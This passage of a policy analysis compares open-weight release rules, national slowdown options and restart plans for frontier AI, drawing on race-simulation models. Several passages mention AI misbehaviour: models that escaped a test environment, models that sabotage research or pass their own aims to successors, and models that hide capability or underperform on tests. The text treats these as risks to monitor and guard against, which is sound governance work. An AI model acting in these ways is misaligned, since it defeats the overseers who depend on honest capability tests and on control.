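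A release also increases the number of groups that can attempt a secret project. Suppose there are fifty groups, each with a hundredth of the leader's chips and a 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and inspectors take a year on average to find a secret project. The chance that one of the groups succeeds is then about 0.6 per cent a year after the early release and 5 per cent a year after the late one. Inspectors would probably take longer to find such small groups, so both figures are likely to be too low.

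The calculation also leaves out misuse. A model that can help someone develop a pathogen is dangerous to publish however far off a runaway is, and that danger has almost nothing to do with the chips in the table.

### Comparing release rules

| Rule | What outsiders get | Level to which a later halt can return |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything at once | The frontier |
| Release after a lag | Everything, some months later | The frontier minus the lag, at first |
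| Staged access | Use and study of hosted models, with deeper access for vetted researchers | The last model published earlier |
| Capability ceiling | Any model that tests below a set level | The ceiling |
| No open release | Hosted products only | The last model published earlier |

Full release gives defenders no time to adapt and leaves nobody with a lead when a halt begins. Few people would defend it for a model close to the threshold. A ban on all open releases goes too far, since it would also cover small models that endanger nobody.

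A fixed lag is easy to check and is roughly how the market already behaves, but it works only while the frontier is advancing. Six months into a halt, a six-month rule would let developers publish the most advanced models from before the halt. In the late case of the example, a group with a tenth of the leader's chips that started at that point would need 11 months instead of 16. Under any lag rule, the clock should therefore stop on the day a halt begins.

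Staged access keeps much of the research benefit of open release, because scientists can experiment on a model without having their own copy. Plan A's open data centres are the most generous version. But the host can see what users do and decides who gets in, so staged access does not replace open release for people who value openness as a protection against the host.

A capability ceiling tracks the danger most closely, but it depends on tests. Evaluators would have to test a model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed by further training, and then allow for the improvements that thousands of people will make after publication. They would probably need two ceilings, a lower one for help with biological weapons and a higher one for AI research.

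The worked example suggests where to set the ceiling for AI research. If a government wants two years of warning against a group with a tenth of the leader's chips, developers have to stop publishing six-month-old models when the frontier is about nine months from the threshold. For a group with as many chips as the leader, they have to stop about 23 months before the threshold, but such a group probably has strong models of its own. On the short estimate for December 2026, the threshold is less than a year away, so the frontier would reach the nine-month limit within about three months. On the middle estimate, that limit is more than a year away.

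The most sensible policy is to release ordinary models openly after a delay, but to offer only staged access to any model above a set capability ceiling. Developers could publish today's open models and improved versions of similar strength, since holding those back would hardly reduce the capabilities already available to everyone. They should wait for an outside test before publishing anything clearly stronger.

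### What governments allow

The United States, China and the European Union all took their basic positions on open weights before the events of 2026, so an evaluator should check them for later amendments.

The European Union has the most detailed law, the AI Act. It excuses developers that publish a model under a free and open licence from some of their documentation duties. The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks whether or not it publishes the weights, though the Act doesn't forbid publication as such.

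The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to publish them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits six companies to controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties. China's government promoted open models in its 2025 plan for global AI governance and its domestic "AI Plus" policy, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones.

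That last fact limits what any Western government can do alone. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing, Z.ai and Moonshot AI would still set the floor, unless an American company had been about to publish something stronger. American developers would lose users to Chinese models, and the world would be no further from the threshold. A ceiling on AI research ability would therefore do little unless it included China.

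China has some reason to agree, because its government also has to fear terrorists using a model that matches an expert virologist. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and members of both delegations have written about whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. A ban on publishing models with dangerous biological skills would be a good first subject for the official talks, since it would do little harm to Chinese companies' business. A ceiling on models' AI research ability would hurt their business much more, because the same skills make a model good at coding, which many of their customers want.

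## Choosing how to slow down and how to restart

A ceiling on open releases limits what spreads from the frontier but doesn't slow development there. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed set of options for slowing development within one country. The group would begin with the first of its four options, because it takes the least preparation, and move to the harder ones as auditors gain experience. It would use either the second or the third, but not both.

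### Four rules for one country

The first option is a plain pause. Companies may use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and chips without customers stand idle. No computing is left for training or experiments, and an auditor mainly has to check whether the customers are real. A company can still stockpile training data for the restart, and its engineers can still find cheaper ways to run existing models. Safety research that needs chips stops too. The group would like to allow it, but a regulator would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which the group thinks would be very difficult. It therefore treats this pause as a stopgap.

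Under the second option, a company uses at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company could get around the first minimum by hiring another firm to produce training data with its model and counting the work as customer use, or by training on what customers type. To prevent both, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data. A company could get around the second minimum by passing off capability research as safety research. Publication should make that pointless, since the company would pay for all the computing and its competitors would get the results free.

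But publication can make safety research worse. Some of the most useful experiments run on a company's production code, and a company that has to publish everything will avoid using that code. The group would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5 per cent, low enough that losing all of it to disguised capability research would do little harm. Auditors could approve exceptions, and the minimum would rise to 25 per cent once the arrangement worked.

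Even then, the group assumes in its projections that the published work advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing would. By Gan's formula, getting from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months with half the computing on capability research, about 33 months with 5 per cent and about 28 with 10 per cent. The published work would therefore cancel about five of the 15 months gained.

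The third option would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, a delay three times the longest that Amodei recommends. Auditors would have to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. They would also need a rule for when training ends, because companies keep training models after releasing them. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but companies could use them to hide forbidden work, and the group would drop them if that happened.

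This rule delays the moment when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. If AI turns out not to speed up research much, little is lost by following the rule, so sceptics have less reason to oppose it. But it doesn't stop a company from training a much stronger model and waiting nine months to use it.

Under the fourth option, outside assessors estimate the chance that each company's operations will lead to an irreversible AI takeover in the coming months. The government averages the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and bars any company from exceeding a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. The group takes the 1 per cent figure from an example with three companies in which regulation cuts total risk to about 40 per cent. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

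A risk cap rewards anything that lowers the risk, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved or using a safer method that needs ten times the computing power. The group considers it the best of the four if somebody can run it well. But nobody can check a risk estimate against the outcome, so companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes. A monthly estimate also gives little credit for research that takes years to reduce risk, and it may leave out the danger that a rival steals the model.

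The last three options depend heavily on what auditors can see. METR's deep access to Anthropic is voluntary, and a company could narrow such access if the findings began to harm it. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and AI auditors would need one too. The group believes the government could order a pause now, but concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. Critics say that no federal statute mentions limits on training, that the courts have been narrowing emergency powers, and that an ordinary federal rule takes one to two years to write. Drafting a law is therefore at least as urgent as choosing among the options.

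### When a rival keeps racing

The four rules slow a company at different times. Fixed shares of computing slow it from the first day. A risk cap and an older-model rule have most of their effect near the top of the scale, where the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth most. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests what happens if a foreign rival doesn't also slow down.

In his simulation, the leading country starts at the Automated Coder and follows one rule, while a rival six months behind runs at full speed. Either country can cause a catastrophe, and the rival gains safety knowledge half as fast. Under the risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a set level and moves the freed chips to safety research. Under the older-model rule, its research depends on models from a fixed number of months earlier.

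*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same basic model to estimate how strict such rules have to be. To use up a 12-month lead, the leader would need a ceiling of 4.9 per cent a month (1.6 per cent for each of three companies), a research share of 7.7 per cent, or a 21-month wait before models may help with research.

The two late-acting rules lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, from 75 per cent to 65 per cent under the ceiling and 68 per cent under the older-model rule. But they raise the chance that either country causes one, from 80 per cent if both race to 97 per cent under the ceiling and 87 per cent under the older-model rule.

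They do harm because the leader spends its extra months near the top of the scale, where the rival catches up with less safety knowledge and no rule to slow it. At one point under the ceiling, the rival would need only a month and a half to catch up if the leader stopped. The rival contributes 13 percentage points of the total risk in the race and 47 under the ceiling.

Fixed shares of 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety lower the total risk to 41 per cent. About three quarters of that remaining risk comes from the rival.

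| What the leader does while the rival races | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
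| Raises safety to 25% without slowing | 57% | 99% |
| Lets only older models do research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The two pauses in the table are the same length and differ only in how the chips are used. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no chips and that the rest grows with the square root of the computing it gets. Under those assumptions, the leader learns about safety more than four times as fast when it moves its research chips to safety as when all its chips serve customers. The AI Futures Project's first option, using all chips to serve customers, is the easiest to audit but reduces the risk far less, so a government that starts with it should add safety research as soon as auditors can check it.

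The middle column assumes what Gan calls first-arrival closure, meaning that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by intervening defensively against the other's systems. Without this assumption, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

In that case, the rival's knowledge of safety matters more than which rule the leader picks. The figure after the pause falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the rival learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47 per cent if it keeps its slower rate but also adopts half of what the leader discovers. Publishing safety findings is therefore one of the most useful things a country can do when slowing down alone.

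Gan's comparison is somewhat unfair to the late-acting rules. He reports the best research share for a leader whose rival is racing, but not the best ceiling or waiting period for the same case. A real government would also adjust. The AI Futures Project would loosen the risk cap if China sped up, although that gives up the late slowing that made the cap attractive.

Gan assumes a steady rate of safety learning, which also favours early delay, so fixed shares do better in his model even without a rival. In his paper on racing companies, a 7.7 per cent research share delays the finish by 12 months and leaves a 47 per cent risk, lower than either late-acting rule achieves on the leader's own frontier. The ranking could change if stronger models make safety research much more productive. The finding that late slowing lets a racing rival catch up doesn't depend on steady safety learning, and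 it is a good reason not to rely on a risk cap or an older-model rule unless the rival accepts one too.

### One company, one country or two

Most of the slowing in 2026 has come from companies acting alone. In Gan's paper on racing companies, a common rule for three rivals stretches the run from 18 to 69 months and cuts the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one of the three cuts its research share to the 0.06 per cent that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

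The race for customers explains most of the difference. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative danger by 8.3 percentage points, and 7.5 of those points come from the race for customers. This split partly reflects a starting assumption, because Gan set the strength of this motive so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research.

When one company makes a small cut, the others could speed up. With three companies, the other two slow down if the market prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

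The number of companies also matters. Two rivals would put only 11 per cent of their computing power into research and take about 28 months, while four or five would race as fast as they could. These figures assume that each additional company has as much computing power as the others.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which leaves companies free to choose their speed. If audits pushed every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies would use the extra safety to go faster and raise their research share to 75 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the same safety effort were combined with a common limit on speed.

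Companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves might run into competition law. Under American guidance, joint research and standard-setting are judged case by case, but an agreement on prices or output would be treated more strictly. A government rule avoids most of that problem and also binds unwilling companies.

A whole country can't follow the 69-month schedule while a foreign rival races, because in Gan's model the rival overtakes it after about 13.6 months. It can pause alone for about a year. A 12-month unilateral pause, with the freed chips used for safety research, leaves a total risk of 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a 12-month mutual pause. The two risks are close because the rival spends that year reaching the level at which the leader stopped, and the model includes no risk from the rival below the Automated Coder level. The leader then restarts with four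 times as many chips and finishes first.

After 12 months, a unilateral pause gets much worse, because the rival passes the leader and enters the dangerous part of the scale alone. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so they can keep pausing. The risk after a 48-month joint pause falls to 1.5 per cent, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger and nobody cheats. Halving the rate at which the rival copies the leader would extend the longest safe unilateral pause to about 15 months and lower the risk after it to 18 per cent.

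A mutual pause is harder to set up. The AI Futures Project expects that two unprepared countries might have to switch off most of their advanced chips for a while, because neither could trust the other's account of how it was using its chips. Equipment that restricts a data centre to serving existing models would make that unnecessary, but engineers still have to develop it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without any government. In their model, each company chooses a speed between zero and a maximum, and safety advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Own progress raises a company's profit at a rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Moving together at the speed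 of safety is worth at least as much to them as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate. Suppose safety moves at half the maximum speed, and profits grow by 4 per cent a month when both companies go flat out. Pacing then pays once racing carries a risk of about 2 per cent a month.

Pacing lasts only if neither company can gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the risk is low and always pace when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patience make pacing easier. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a company that shows its models only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model assumes that both companies agree on how dangerous racing is, but real companies disagree about this.

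The finding about hidden progress is a reason to be careful with rules that delay only public releases, because they lengthen the time in which competitors can't see a company's best model. The AI Futures Project's older-model rule would probably shorten that time, since companies would release a model before their own researchers could use it.

### The objection that China will not pause

Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026 because he thought China would not join one. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because China would have weaker American models to copy and steal. The United States could speed up again whenever Chinese dominance looked close. China might also follow the American example, since it too has an interest in safe AI development.

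The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. China's Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and an AI that caused chaos in China would threaten it. The party probably thinks it has its own companies under control and worries more that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. President Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. The state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions for the talks. It asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and ordinary competition, and for proof that any rules would also bind American companies.

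The think tank proposed that the two governments set up an emergency channel, define what counts as a genuine security threat, start a working group on pacing, publish their alignment research and have their presidents issue a joint statement. The governments have since announced the channel and further talks, but there is still no evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on development.

Bessent's objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a pause of several months, because the United States could pause that long and keep its lead, and it doesn't apply to a mutual pause. The promise to speed up again is useful only if American intelligence notices in time that China is catching up and the companies can restart quickly. Both the monitoring and the restart are easier to prepare before a pause than during one.

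### How the 2026 pauses ended

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the July attacks and had largely resumed it by September, once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. Both said at the time that they would welcome a coordinated slowdown.

The US government also held models back in 2026. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for some weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. This amounted to a licensing system with unpublished rules, and it exempted Chinese open-weight models. The episode shows that an administration hostile to regulation can act quickly without a new law. But the government restricted releases rather than development, and because its criteria were secret, outsiders could not judge why the models came back.

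Restarting after the July incidents was fairly simple because the companies had a specific problem to fix. Models had escaped from a test environment, so the companies could improve their safeguards and continue. If a halt begins because AI research is accelerating, there is no similar fix to show when to restart. Anthropic based its later delay on a date instead, and plans to begin pretraining its next model no earlier than January. A date is acceptable for a six-week delay, but if a year-long halt ended on a set date, development would restart whether or not anyone had learned anything.

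### Deciding when and how to restart

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a halt lasts D/g months, where D is how many months of full-speed progress the frontier is ahead of safety, and g is the fraction of full speed at which safety moves. A six-month gap takes a year to close if safety moves at half speed, and two years at quarter speed. Afterwards, the companies advance only as fast as safety does, because going back to full speed would reopen the gap.

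Nobody can measure D or g, but evaluators can look for indirect evidence of them. They can check whether the failures that led to the halt still occur, whether monitors catch a model deliberately trained to sabotage research, and whether the safeguards would hold for the larger models that the accumulated chips now make possible. Low scores on capability tests aren't enough, since a company or a model may be holding back. The AI Futures Project proposes training models further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and using AI auditors to search research records for signs that a model was trained to underperform.

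Few of those who could judge this evidence are neutral. Companies gain from an early restart, and an inspection agency whose budget depends on the halt may gain from prolonging it. It seems best to have several outside groups assess the evidence, as in the AI Futures Project's risk cap, and to let governments decide whether to restart, with a requirement that they respond publicly to the assessment.

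They also need to agree on whether a halt ends or continues if nobody decides. A domestic halt should probably end on a fixed date unless the assessors object, because the lead that makes it possible is running out. An international halt can continue until both governments agree to end it, since no rival is openly gaining on them.

A fixed restart date also gives some protection against cheating. If the leader restarts before a cheater could catch up, it keeps its lead even if inspectors miss the cheating. The time a cheater needs to catch up shrinks during a halt, so the longest safe wait until the restart shrinks too. Renewing the agreement removes this protection, because a secret programme continues while the leader waits. Inspectors should therefore search hardest just before each renewal.

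After a halt, developers should not return immediately to their old research share. The table applies Gan's inputs to a halt at the Automated Coder during which chips kept doubling every six months.

| Length of the halt | Chips compared with the first day | Months to top-expert-dominating AI at the old 50% research share | Research share that restores the original 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 14 | 25% |
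| 12 months | 4 times | 11 | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 | 3% |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 | 0.8% |

After a two-year halt, a company that returned to its old research share would cross the whole scale in less than seven months. The agreement should therefore set specific research shares for the restart in advance, with a lower share for a longer halt. Even the values in the last column would only restore the original speed, which was dangerous enough to justify a halt.

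A careful restart would begin with training runs no larger than the last ones before the halt. Outside evaluators would test each new model before it helped with AI research, and the share of that research models could do would rise only after a model behaved as expected. Each company would also need a written plan for what to do if a training run produced a far more capable model than it intended.

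The agreement could also collapse and leave both sides with the chips that accumulated under it. Plan A's safeguard is to destroy data centres. A less drastic one is for each country to write the limits into its own law, with a notice period of several months, so that they stay in force for a while after the treaty ends.

If its follower is weak, the leader also doesn't need to return to full speed at once, because using a small share of its computing power for research will keep it ahead. That won't be enough against a rival with similar chips. Whatever share it chooses, the leader must keep its research teams and code ready to restart quickly. The other side will see this as preparation for a breakout, so inspectors from both countries should know what each is keeping ready and why.

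### Signs that a slowdown is making a runaway more likely

Evaluators should check for these signs at every review. Any one of them may have a harmless explanation, but if several appear together, governments should tighten the limits on chips and methods, or begin a controlled restart while there is still time.

- The frontier companies' stock of chips keeps doubling, and nobody has fixed the research share for the day the halt ends.
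- More developers are within two or three months of the frozen level than when the halt began, or an open-weight model has reached it.
- A rival would now need less time to catch up than inspectors need to find a secret programme and the leader needs to restart.
- The rule slows the leader mainly at high levels of capability, while a foreign rival runs at full speed.
- The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release is growing, or an evaluator has lost access.
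- The freed chips serve customers, safety teams have no more computing than before, and nobody can name a safeguard that the halt made possible.
- Training runs below the legal limit now produce models that would have needed a forbidden run a year earlier.
- Permitted models do a growing share of AI research without any new training run.
- New developers outside the rule are hiring staff and raising money at the expense of those inside it.
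- Companies are stockpiling training data and practice environments for a known restart date.
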